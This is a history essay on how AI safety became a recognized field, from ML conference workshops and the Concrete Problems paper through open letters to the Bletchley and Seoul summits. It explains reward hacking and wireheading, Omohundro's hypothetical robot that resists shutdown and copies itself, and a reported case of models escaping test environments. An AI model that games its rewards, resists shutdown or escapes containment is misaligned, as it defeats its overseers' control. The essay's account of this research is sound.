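The symposium also had panels on when general AI might arrive and on research priorities. Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese company Baidu, had previously compared worrying about general AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. According to *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* (Krakovna, 2015), he changed the comparison at the symposium to overpopulation on Alpha Centauri. He argued that even the best forecasters cannot see five years ahead, so longer predictions are useless. Shanahan replied that if the future was that hard to predict, Ng could not rule out general AI within 20 years either. Yet Ng also endorsed research on long-term safety, saying that it was not his cup of tea but that someone should be doing it.

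Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, thought AI safety was both overblown and underemphasized. His research suggestions included ways to interrupt and contain AI systems, and formal versions of thought experiments such as those in *Superintelligence*.

Viktoriya Krakovna, who had co-founded the Future of Life Institute and helped run the symposium, had reason to present it as a success, but her report includes both Ng's mockery and his endorsement. She also noted that attendance at NIPS had almost doubled in a year, to nearly 4,000 people for about 400 accepted papers. That growth would have given any topic on the programme a larger audience in 2015 than in 2014.

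### "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild"

On 23 June 2016, ICML hosted a workshop in New York called "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild". In the call for papers, Steinhardt (2016) asked how people could be confident that a system with a good record would still perform well on unfamiliar or deliberately misleading inputs, giving self-driving cars and automated surgical assistants as examples. Engineers could see the point of this question whatever they thought about superintelligence. But the description in the ICML programme also included the aim of keeping AI systems "robust and beneficial in the long run", which is close to the wording of the 2015 open letter.

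Two of the six organizers, Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor, worked at MIRI. Jacob Steinhardt had attended the Puerto Rico conference for Open Philanthropy. Thomas Dietterich had sat on the 2009 panel and held a grant from Musk's programme. The other two, Weller and Percy Liang, had taken part in the NIPS symposium. This overlap is the best evidence that the Puerto Rico conference indirectly helped to create publication venues, as an event with a weak mandate can.

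The workshop returned at NIPS in December 2016 with 29 papers. According to CSER's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, such workshops "embed safety in the wider field, and provide a publication venue". CSER co-sponsored this one, so its account reflects its hopes as much as the results. The organizers' abstract, in NIPS's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, still presented the subject as reliability engineering, as did the description of the 2017 ICML edition. At NIPS that December, however, the successor was called "Aligned AI" and concentrated on the long term. Within 18 months, organizers had replaced a name that could have covered any careful engineering with one that referred to the disputed problem itself.

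### How two speculative problems became research topics

On 22 June 2016, the day before the first reliability workshop, Google announced the paper that gave these researchers much of their vocabulary. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), by six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, set out five problems they considered ready for experiments. One of the six researchers, Paul Christiano, was working on a grant from the Future of Life Institute's programme. Chris Olah wrote in the announcement, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016), that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative".

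Two of the five problems had well-known earlier versions. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligent machine with the goal of making paperclips. In the passage quoted by LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer*, the machine turns the earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, gave the other example in a 2008 lecture, which he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). His chess-playing robot counts its wins in an internal register. If its goal is to make that number as large as possible, it can just increase the number without playing chess. He compared this to rats with wires in their pleasure centres that pressed a lever and ignored food, which is why researchers call the problem "wireheading".

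| Problem | Older example | Example in *Concrete Problems* | Proposed experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | A machine converts the earth into paperclip factories | A robot moving a box knocks over a vase, since its reward covers only the box | Put vases in different places in each trial, and see whether the robot learns to avoid them without instructions |
| Reward hacking | A chess robot increases its own win counter | A cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess closes its eyes | Let a simulated agent distort its own perception, and see whether it still pursues the real goal |

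The new examples are smaller and rather comic, but they differ mainly in that a reviewer can check whether a proposed solution works. For side effects, the obvious remedy is to penalize the robot for changing its surroundings. The penalty could be the distance *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀) between the room's current state, *s*ᵢ, and its starting state, *s*₀. Amodei and colleagues point out that this robot would also try to prevent everyone else from changing the room. They therefore suggest comparing the future the robot's actions lead to with the one that would follow if it did nothing. But doing nothing can be dangerous if the robot is carrying something heavy. The result also depends on how the programmer describes the room, since a spinning fan might count as constant or as constantly changing.

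Another proposal was to limit the robot's influence over its surroundings. Information theory already had a measure for this, called empowerment, which is roughly how much information an agent's actions can convey to its future surroundings. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that this measure was flawed too, because a button that cuts power to a million homes gives an agent only one bit of empowerment, since the agent can only press it or leave it alone. They described the problem specifically enough that a graduate student could read these pages and start work on a better measure.

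"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also suggested remedies for reward hacking and noted their limits. Capping the total reward could discourage extreme strategies, but would not stop a cleaning robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing dirt. Designers could also leave deliberate weaknesses in a system as "trip wires" and shut it down if it exploited one, although a capable enough system might recognize the trap. That possibility and wireheading, which the paper discusses by name, both come from the older literature about cunning machines.

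*Concrete Problems* left out some of the earlier argument. Omohundro's robot also resists being switched off, copies itself onto other computers and steals resources, because all of these help it to win more games. *Concrete Problems* mentions shutdown only briefly. Amodei and colleagues wrote that accidents could be discussed productively without invoking "extreme scenarios", and placed MIRI's work "at a more philosophical level" than their own. A reader could therefore accept the whole research programme without deciding whether superintelligent machines were possible. The 2015 research priorities had similarly let readers leave that question open by comparing safety research to fire insurance, but readers still had to imagine a distant catastrophe, which was much harder to picture than the broken vase in *Concrete Problems*.

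Researchers soon took up the problems. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), which calls the paper a landmark, describes a side-effects test in AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of simple simulated environments. The agent has to get from one place to another without doing anything irreversible. In 2016, OpenAI used its own collection of games and other environments for what the Future of Life Institute called an entertaining demonstration of reward hacking.

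By 2017 related work had reached the main track of NIPS. Krakovna (2018), in *Deep Safety*, describes inverse reward design, a method in which an agent treats its reward as a clue to what the designer wanted. If its training never included lava, the agent cannot tell whether the designer would mind it, so it avoids lava. Krakovna noted that it might avoid gold for the same reason. Christiano and others taught simulated robots tasks such as a backflip by asking people which of two short clips was closer to the goal. Developers later used a version of this method to train chatbots.

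Some of the paper's five problems were not new, so its influence is easy to overstate. Amodei and colleagues acknowledged a large body of earlier research on safe exploration, which means learning by trial and error without doing serious damage, and on how systems handle conditions unlike those in their training. Researchers in those areas could now call their work AI safety without changing it. There was much less earlier research on side effects and reward hacking, so later papers on these problems are better evidence that the AI safety label attracted new work.

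### Polite but uninterested

David Krueger, later a prominent AI safety researcher, was beginning a doctorate in machine learning in these years. He remembers colleagues openly mocking AI safety at first, but by about 2016 they were mostly polite about it. When strangers at conferences asked what he worked on, he would say he was trying to stop AI from taking over the world and killing everyone. They would say that was cool and tell him about their own research on computer vision or some other topic. If he asked whether they were worried too, they said not really. He began to feel that they saw him as a member of a cult and were changing the subject to avoid hearing his beliefs.

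Krueger wrote this about a decade later, and people may have changed the subject because of how he introduced his work. But Ng had expressed much the same attitude in front of an audience in 2015. Other researchers were less courteous. Conn (2016) recalled in *Transcript* that at the four symposia on AI the White House held in the summer of 2016, researchers often stood up to insist that talks should cover only short-term issues.

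Krueger gives *Concrete Problems* and the first safety workshop at a leading machine learning conference some credit for making the topic legitimate. Colleagues accepted his working on it before they believed in the danger, because academics are used to letting one another pursue speculative ideas. Second-order judgements of legitimacy had therefore changed before first-order ones. Krueger says large language models brought the next big change by showing the whole profession that the problems were real. His account supports the claim that conferences made safety research acceptable, but it also supports the rival explanation that technical progress later led people to believe in it.

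### What the format favoured

In May 2019 the ICLR conference hosted the "Safe ML" workshop, partly to bring together researchers working on near-term and long-term safety. About 100 people came. *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (Krakovna, 2019) counts the 35 accepted papers by topic. Only 5 concerned long-term safety, while 14 concerned adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a system misclassify them. The other 16 covered interpretability, fairness, privacy and several other subjects.

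The organizers had not planned this imbalance. Half of the near-term submissions were about adversarial examples, and the accepted papers reflected this. The topic suits the format because researchers can attack a standard image classifier, defend it, and report the error rate before and after. Ian Goodfellow, one of the speakers, urged researchers to consider more realistic attacks than tiny alterations to an image. A panel also warned that solutions to near-term problems might not carry over to long-term ones, even where the problems look alike. The number of safety papers at a conference could therefore grow without much progress on the danger that had prompted the first workshops.

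Some researchers adapted the older arguments to the conference format. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, a paper for a 2016 AAAI workshop, Benson-Tilsen and Soares tried to formalize Omohundro's claim that almost any advanced AI would seek resources. They called the earlier arguments "intuitively compelling" but "primarily philosophical". Much other work contained no theorems or experiments and stayed on blogs and forums such as LessWrong and, from 2018, the Alignment Forum.

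The forums let people develop an idea at length before anyone knew how to test it. The section of *Concrete Problems* on supervising AI systems, for example, draws heavily on an informal essay that one of its co-authors had posted online. But a forum post does little for an academic career, and few sceptical outsiders review it. Most of the profession would not see an idea until someone restated it as a conference paper, and the parts that were hardest to test were the most likely to be left out.

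### A conference of its own

Two regular safety workshops began in 2019, SafeAI at AAAI and AISafety at IJCAI. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) reported that there was still "no independent conference for this field", although safety workshops and panels had become a fixture at NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI.

Research on fairness in machine learning had developed faster. It too started with a workshop at ICML, but according to Dean and colleagues it had its own conference, now called FAccT, from 2017. One likely reason is that fairness researchers could point to harm that had already happened. Dean and colleagues mention an investigation by the news organization ProPublica into racial inequalities in software that American courts used when deciding whom to detain before trial. Lawyers and social scientists had an interest in such cases and little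 reason to publish at NeurIPS. Safety researchers mostly came from machine learning or wanted the approval of people who did, so they had more to lose by leaving its conferences.

NeurIPS hosted a workshop on machine learning safety in December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The organizers had planned it months earlier, so it was not a response to the chatbot. ChatGPT and the public alarm that followed may well have contributed to the next two steps. AAAI added a special track on AI alignment to its 2025 conference, so researchers could submit full papers as alignment research to reviewers who knew the subject. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), founded in 2024 with Russell as president, held its first conference in Paris on 6 and 7 February 2025, just before a government summit there. The conference had more than 40 talks, and its speakers included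 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning who had come to fear it, and critics of the industry such as Kate Crawford and Margaret Mitchell. By then governments had been holding summits on AI safety for more than a year, so the conference was more a result of the field's new standing than a cause of it.

IASEAI set out to include lawyers, social scientists and ethicists, whom the machine learning conferences had attracted less. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17, recruiting mainly through IASEAI's 2026 conference. About a third of those surveyed did mainly technical work. Some interviewees liked the mix of disciplines, but one said that "the safety groups have money and presence", and another felt that attempts to bring them together had not quite worked that year. The interviewees had volunteered,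 and many already favoured research with human participants, so they may have been unusually dissatisfied.

Researchers also described practical reasons why the older format persists. One lost a grant and could not run a study of how people interact with AI, which would have cost about $300,000. Another estimated that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000. A technical researcher suspected prejudice in the other direction too, with many people in AI safety not expecting good work from traditional academia. A doctoral student whose adviser was interested only in benchmarks planned to fit the social questions they cared about into a thesis that would still look like ordinary AI research.

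## What do open letters add?

Machine learning conferences reached the profession, but few ministers or newspaper readers attend them. Open letters reached ministers and newspaper readers in 2023. A letter is not a field-configuring event, since its signatories need not meet, but publishing a list of famous names can give it some ceremony, and it can earn the signatories a reputation. It has no mandate, however, because the signatories have no power to decide what they ask for.

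An open letter can make many private opinions public at once. A researcher who reads the list of signatories learns how many respected colleagues agree, or are at least willing to say so, and she takes less of a risk by speaking too. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* gives this as one of its purposes. Its organizers wrote that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared that concern. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. An anonymous survey could give the researcher similar numbers, but no names to point to if a colleague laughed at her.

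### How a list of names can tip a group

Suppose 100 researchers privately think AI could be very dangerous, but most will say so only after a certain number of others have. Sociologists call that number a person's threshold.

| Researchers | Others who must speak first |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0 |
| 16 | 10 |
| 30 | 20 |
| 50 | 50 |

Without a letter, the first four speak and no one else does, because everyone else would need more than four people to speak first. An outsider would conclude that 96 of the 100 are not worried.

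Now suppose an organizer approaches people privately and promises to publish all their names on the same day. The four agree, and so do seven of the next 16, because each of the seven will appear alongside ten others. After the list of 11 is published, the other nine members of that group speak too, which makes 20. Those 20 are enough for the group of 30 to speak, and the resulting 50 are enough for everyone else. All 100 have now spoken, although nobody has changed their mind about AI.

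Small differences can prevent this. If the group of 30 needed 25 others instead of 20, the process would stop at 20 speakers. If readers suspected that two of the 11 names were false, they would count only nine, and nobody would follow. The example also assumes that everyone means the same thing by signing, which was not true of the best-known letter.

### The call for a pause

The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. It called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training "AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable and include every key developer, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the companies did not arrange the pause quickly. Developers and independent experts should use the time to write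 shared safety rules for outsiders to audit.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the letter in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several campaigning organizations. The other signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, first saw it when the institute asked them to sign. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 names on 29 March, when OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not yet commented.

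The institute argued that the companies might welcome a pause, since a public commitment by all of them would free each from the pressure to keep up, but none of the leading developers paused. Earlier letters had achieved more when the signatories had something to withhold. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) describes how 50 researchers threatened in April 2018 to boycott a South Korean university over its links with an arms company. The university soon said that it would not develop autonomous weapons. The same month, 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, the company's work for the US Department of Defense, and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Belfield attributes such successes partly to the scarcity of AI specialists, whom companies needed to keep. Most signatories of the pause letter did not work for the companies it addressed,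 and they made no threats.

The letter did get attention. Within days the institute reported that UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, had used the letter to urge governments to move faster on the agency's principles for AI ethics. Newspapers in many countries debated whether a pause was possible or wise.

### Why people signed

For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) wrote to the first hundred signatories whose email addresses were public and to nearly all the early signatories from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where both researchers were based. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people.

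Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the catastrophe that parts of the letter describe. One had not read the whole letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, but saw that the leading names would attract attention.

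The signatories agreed that companies were developing AI too fast, and they hoped a public statement would have some influence. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious". Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to reach regulators, who he believed would make more difference than a thousand signatures. Many signatories were more worried about misinformation, lost jobs and careless engineering than about human extinction.

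Only about a quarter of those approached took part. Early signatories, many of whom the institute had contacted personally, may also have differed from the thousands who signed online. Struckman and Kupiec did not set out to interview people who had declined to sign, so they could not learn why those people declined. But 37 interviews are enough to show that a signature did not always mean agreement. Anyone who used the list to count the experts who feared extinction or expected a pause would have been badly wrong. The list could still have made other people more willing to speak, because that effect depends on what readers believe about the signatories. Read and colleagues' warning about staged consensus therefore applies here, even if nobody involved was dishonest.

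### One sentence on extinction

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organization in San Francisco, took the opposite approach on 30 May 2023 with a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement included no policy or deadline and did not specify who should act.

IT Brew (2023) reported more than 350 signatories. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, none of whom had signed the call for a pause. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio signed too, but Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them and led AI research at Meta, did not.

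The sentence was harder to misread than the pause letter because it was so short. Everyone who signed it had at least agreed that the risk of extinction deserved serious attention, which many signatories of the pause letter had not. The comparison to pandemics and nuclear weapons probably helped too. Governments already have ministries, treaties and emergency plans for both, so officials could place the danger in a familiar category, and Thaler's experiments suggest that this makes a strange thing seem proper. But the sentence gave officials no guidance on what to do next.

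### Did the letters bring about the British summit?

On 7 June 2023, eight days after the one-sentence extinction statement, the UK government announced that it would host the first major global summit on AI safety. Journalists noticed the timing. City AM's *Sunak in DC* mentioned both the summit and the "nuclear war" warnings of AI's creators in its headline. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) recalled that policymakers had been "in a state of panic" when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the summit. The article mentioned the extinction statement, but also that lawmakers were only starting to work out how to respond to chatbots such as ChatGPT.

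None of this shows that the statement caused the decision. Eight days is very little time to plan an international summit and raise it with the White House, so officials had probably begun before 30 May. Sunak had also met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on 24 May, and could have heard their views then without needing a letter. The government's announcement began with the rapid advance of the technology.

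Better evidence comes from October, when Sunak quoted the extinction statement in full in a speech on AI shortly before the summit and described it as the view of hundreds of leading experts. By then, at least, he found it useful for explaining why a government should concern itself with a danger that most voters knew from films. The statement therefore contributed to legitimacy, whether or not it influenced the original decision. The pause letter appeared eleven weeks before the announcement, so it had more time to affect the decision, but the evidence for a direct link is even weaker. The letters probably made the summit easier to announce and defend. Without them, ChatGPT and GPT-4 would still have brought AI to ministers' attention that year, though perhaps as an issue of jobs or misinformation.

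### What company leaders would sign

Later letters made more specific demands. In September 2025 Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel laureate, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines during the United Nations General Assembly. Three research organizations had drafted it, and more than 200 public figures signed it. The signatories wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on AI uses and behaviours that should never be allowed, with some means of enforcement. At the start of December 2026 governments had not reached such an agreement.

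On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental work. The ban would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 initial signatories, including Hinton, Prince Harry and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. The institute's website now shows 134,015. In its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign a letter on AI safety. The leaders of the main AI companies did not sign, according to *Open letter demands halt to superintelligence development*, on the blog Stephen's Lighthouse, although Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, did.

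Trade unions and religious groups were among the organizations that endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) the following March. Their support is evidence that concern had spread well beyond computer science, but it gives a sceptical machine learning researcher much less evidence of what her colleagues think.

Everyone who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter published on 28 July, worked for a company developing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", in case AI systems began to improve their successors faster than people could understand or control. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories,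 and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the letter. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

| Letter | Demand | Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Pause, March 2023 | Stop training the largest models for six months | None signed |
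| Extinction, May 2023 | Treat the risk as a global priority | All three signed |
| Red lines, September 2025 | An enforceable international agreement by the end of 2026 | None signed |
| Superintelligence, October 2025 | A ban until it is safe and the public agrees | None signed |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Develop the means to slow down later | Amodei signed, and OpenAI endorsed it as a company |

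Company leaders signed when a letter required nothing of them right away. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz describes a trade-off between how much a letter says and who will sign it. He thought the 2026 letter made the best available trade-off, partly because it separated preparing for a slowdown from starting one. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, similarly told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

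Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter conceded too much. In comments that Mowshowitz reproduces, he criticized it for "softpedaling". For example, a signatory might use "emerging risks" to mean the end of humanity, while a reader might think of recent security failures. Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate and defended it. Readers of the 2026 letter could easily think its signatories less alarmed than they were. Struckman and Kupiec found the opposite problem with the pause letter, whose readers were liable to overestimate the signatories' alarm.

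The threshold example fits *Pacing the Frontier* better than the other letters. Employees of rival companies rarely learn in public that they share a worry, and criticizing the race could harm their careers. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had moved to another company, wrote that he had signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. A copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved on the first day has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Signing anonymously carries little risk for a nervous employee, but it reassures colleagues less than a name would. A tally quoted by Mowshowitz put the first day's signatories at 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. These shares are rough because the staff numbers came from LinkedIn, and they don't show whether the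 other employees disagreed, kept quiet or had not been asked.

By 4 August the letter had more than 1,300 signatories, and the US congressman Josh Gottheimer had endorsed it in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition* (2026). His stated reason was that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their test environments and hacked real organizations. OpenAI had disclosed its case only a week before the letter appeared. Like the doping conference in Lausanne, the letter followed a shock, and some of the response would have come even without the letter.

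### False names, present harms and free publicity

Critics of the pause letter first attacked its list of signatories. The Future of Life Institute admitted that people had "incorrectly and maliciously" added names after somebody shared the letter on social media before its planned release. It tightened its checks and said all the names at the top of the list were now genuine. Struckman and Kupiec reported more than 50,000 signatures within two months, but the institute's page now shows 31,810, so it may have removed many it could not verify. The Center for AI Safety avoided most of this trouble by making signatories confirm their work email addresses. In the threshold example, two doubtful names out of 11 were enough to stop everyone else, so a few well-publicized forgeries could do disproportionate damage.

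A second complaint was that talk of future catastrophe drew attention away from harm that AI was already doing. The first work the pause letter cites is a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, and several of its authors publicly objected to the letter on these grounds. The institute replied that it was also deeply concerned about discrimination, misinformation and concentrated economic power, and that the problems were "not mutually exclusive". The interviews with signatories support this reply, since many had signed because of present problems. They are weaker evidence against the complaint about attention, because the two topics compete for news coverage and extinction makes a better headline than biased software.

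Others said that the letters advertised the companies' products, because a machine that might end civilization must be very powerful. The institute answered that the systems really were becoming powerful and that many companies had made human-level AI their stated goal. The charge is unconvincing against a letter that asked those companies to stop work. It has more force against the extinction statement, which let three chief executives appear responsible without giving anything up, although Hinton and Bengio had no AI company to promote. Critics revived the charge in 2026. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) listed complaints of virtue signalling, naivety about China and regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. It added that the companies were asking Washington to halt work that they could in theory halt themselves.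 According to the letter, no company or country can risk slowing down alone. That is plausible, but a company with no intention of slowing down would say the same.

### A rival letter on openness

In October 2023, shortly before Rishi Sunak's AI summit, Mozilla and Columbia University coordinated a letter opposing restrictions on open models, which anyone can download, inspect and modify. Governments might impose such restrictions if they came to see powerful AI as dangerous. More than 1,800 signatories wrote that for AI safety and security "openness is an antidote not a poison". They argued that outsiders can find and repair faults only in systems they can examine.

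The signatories claimed AI safety as their own cause instead of rejecting it as a distraction. Claiming it would have been pointless if the term had carried no weight with governments. The letter also led to meetings, the reverse of 2015, when a conference produced a letter. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) describes a gathering of more than 45 specialists in San Francisco in November 2024, after six weeks of preparation. The participants wrote a research agenda on openness and safety, which informed parts of the French government's AI summit the following February. François and colleagues organized the process themselves, so their account of its influence is a friendly one, but the agenda and meetings are more than most open letters produce.

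The same argument returned in July 2026 with much richer backers. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reports that Microsoft led a letter in favour of open models, and that 235 companies signed it, including the chip-maker Nvidia. It appeared four days before *Pacing the Frontier*, and OpenAI supported both. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) presented the two as competing theories of danger, one about power in too few hands and the other about capabilities that nobody could contain.

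## What did the Bletchley and Seoul summits create?

The British government held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and South Korea and Britain jointly held the Seoul summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. By early 2025 several governments had institutes for testing advanced AI, connected by a network, and nearly a hundred experts had produced an international report on the risks. Some of this work had begun before the first summit, however, and might have continued without it.

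### What a government can add

A government can put a research topic in its annual budget and create official posts for it, whereas a workshop can persuade researchers that the topic is respectable but has no money to employ them. Young computer scientists who worried about hiring committees could now apply to a public body with "AI safety" in its name.

Governments can also get access to knowledge and AI models that universities cannot. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) argued that only governments can test AI for dangers to national security, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. For example, someone checking whether a chatbot could help build a biological weapon has to know which of its answers are right. The tests also require unreleased models, which companies are more likely to show to a government than to a professor.

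One government's decision gives others a reason to act. Researchers can ignore a workshop on another campus, but a government invited to a summit has to decide whom to send and what that person will say. If Britain then sets up an institute, officials in Washington or Tokyo need someone to work with it, and they may not want Britain to write the technical standards alone.

Michelle Donelan, the British science minister, acknowledged that the subject still seemed strange. In her foreword to the institute's founding paper, she called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity" and quoted the mathematician I. J. Good's view that it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously. Good had worked with Turing at Bletchley and in 1965 described the intelligence explosion that the 2009 panel later doubted. Donelan promised to move the discussion away from "the speculative and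 philosophical". Chris Olah had made a similar promise when he announced *Concrete Problems* in 2016, but he could offer only a list of problems, while Donelan could also offer a laboratory and salaries.

### Why Britain called the summit, and whom it invited

Britain's motives were partly competitive. Rishi Sunak wanted the country to become the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation", according to LBC's *Global representatives gather for Rishi Sunak’s AI safety summit*. He and US president Joe Biden had agreed in June that Britain would host an international summit, as Silicon UK reported in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023).

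According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the Bletchley summit would focus on frontier AI and two dangers, misuse and loss of control. Misuse included using AI to help carry out a biological or cyber attack. Loss of control concerned advanced systems that were meant to follow human values and intentions. Officials left misinformation, discrimination and mass automation to existing talks in other international bodies, such as the Council of Europe, and to each country's own policies. In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research organization in Washington, called this scope precise and the summit a substantive contribution to global AI governance.

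The narrow scope made a two-day discussion manageable, but the summit's name implied a broader one. The same British document defines AI safety as preventing and reducing any kind of harm from AI, including psychological and economic harm. The "AI safety" summit dealt mainly with misuse and loss of control, which encouraged people to treat those two dangers as the whole subject. Critics resented this.

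Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who represented Sunak in the preparations, planned for only about 100 guests at Bletchley because the venue was small and he wanted a focused discussion. According to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023), the places were to be split roughly equally among ministers, company heads, academics and civil society. About 150 people eventually came.

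The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the participants at Bletchley as 27 foreign governments, 40 companies and industry bodies, 46 universities and other organizations, and seven international bodies. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) counted 20 of the 40 industry guests as American. The Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy, both represented at the 2015 Puerto Rico conference, attended, as did the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, which focus on harm that AI already causes. The list includes no trade unions, and its only African governments are those of Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda.

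China sent a vice-minister of science and technology, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba and Tencent were also on the list of participants. Inviting China limited what the declaration could contain, because Beijing and Washington would not both accept a text with much that either disliked.

### What the governments declared

The countries at Bletchley issued a joint statement on the first day. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) begins with the benefits of AI and its risks in daily life, from housing to justice. It then turns to frontier AI, where the signatories saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They attributed the danger to misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating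 to alignment with human intent", and added that nobody fully understands what the most advanced models can do.

Fourteen years after the AAAI panel proposed to reassure the public about loss of control, 28 countries and the European Union were treating loss of control as a matter for governments. The idea had gained considerable standing, though the signatories did not mention extinction or estimate how likely a catastrophe was. They took on no legal duties, and each country could follow its own approach. They recommended that rules be "pro-innovation and proportionate".

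A government could therefore sign for several reasons, including courtesy to the host. The declaration is weak evidence that 28 governments privately feared a catastrophe, just as the pause letter was weak evidence of what its signatories believed. It probably did more to change what people thought others believed. After Bletchley, an official who raised the loss of control of AI at work could point to a text that her own government had signed.

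The summit gave the field a stronger mandate than any earlier AI safety event had, but an uneven one. Each government could commit its own money and staff but could not bind other governments or the companies. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists ideas that participants raised but postponed to later summits in South Korea and France. Several participants wanted to turn companies' voluntary promises into law eventually. Others suggested that developers should have to prove some models safe before releasing them, or that governments should test models early in training. Another proposal was an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure.

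The Bletchley summit served as a deadline for announcements. Seven companies published safety policies on 27 October, Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October, and the American and British governments presented their AI safety institutes on successive days of the summit. Ministers and executives evidently wanted something to show there. There was much less time pressure on difficult decisions, because the organizers had already planned the next two meetings.

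The openness of the discussions was also mixed. On the first day, ministers, executives, researchers and campaigners discussed the risks in small groups, one of which covered loss of control. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs summaries* (2023) records a warning that nobody can withdraw an open model with dangerous capabilities after its release, and an acknowledgement that open models help research. Mozilla, which had just coordinated the open letter defending open models, was on the guest list.

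Attendance was more selective on the second day. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), leaders of ten countries and the European Union met executives from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They agreed that governments should help test the next generation of models before release. China, which had signed the declaration the previous day, was not among the ten countries.

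### Seoul, May 2024

The same governments that made the testing agreement at Bletchley signed the Seoul Declaration six months later: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the European Union. They called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals" and supported the creation of more AI safety institutes (Australian government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024).

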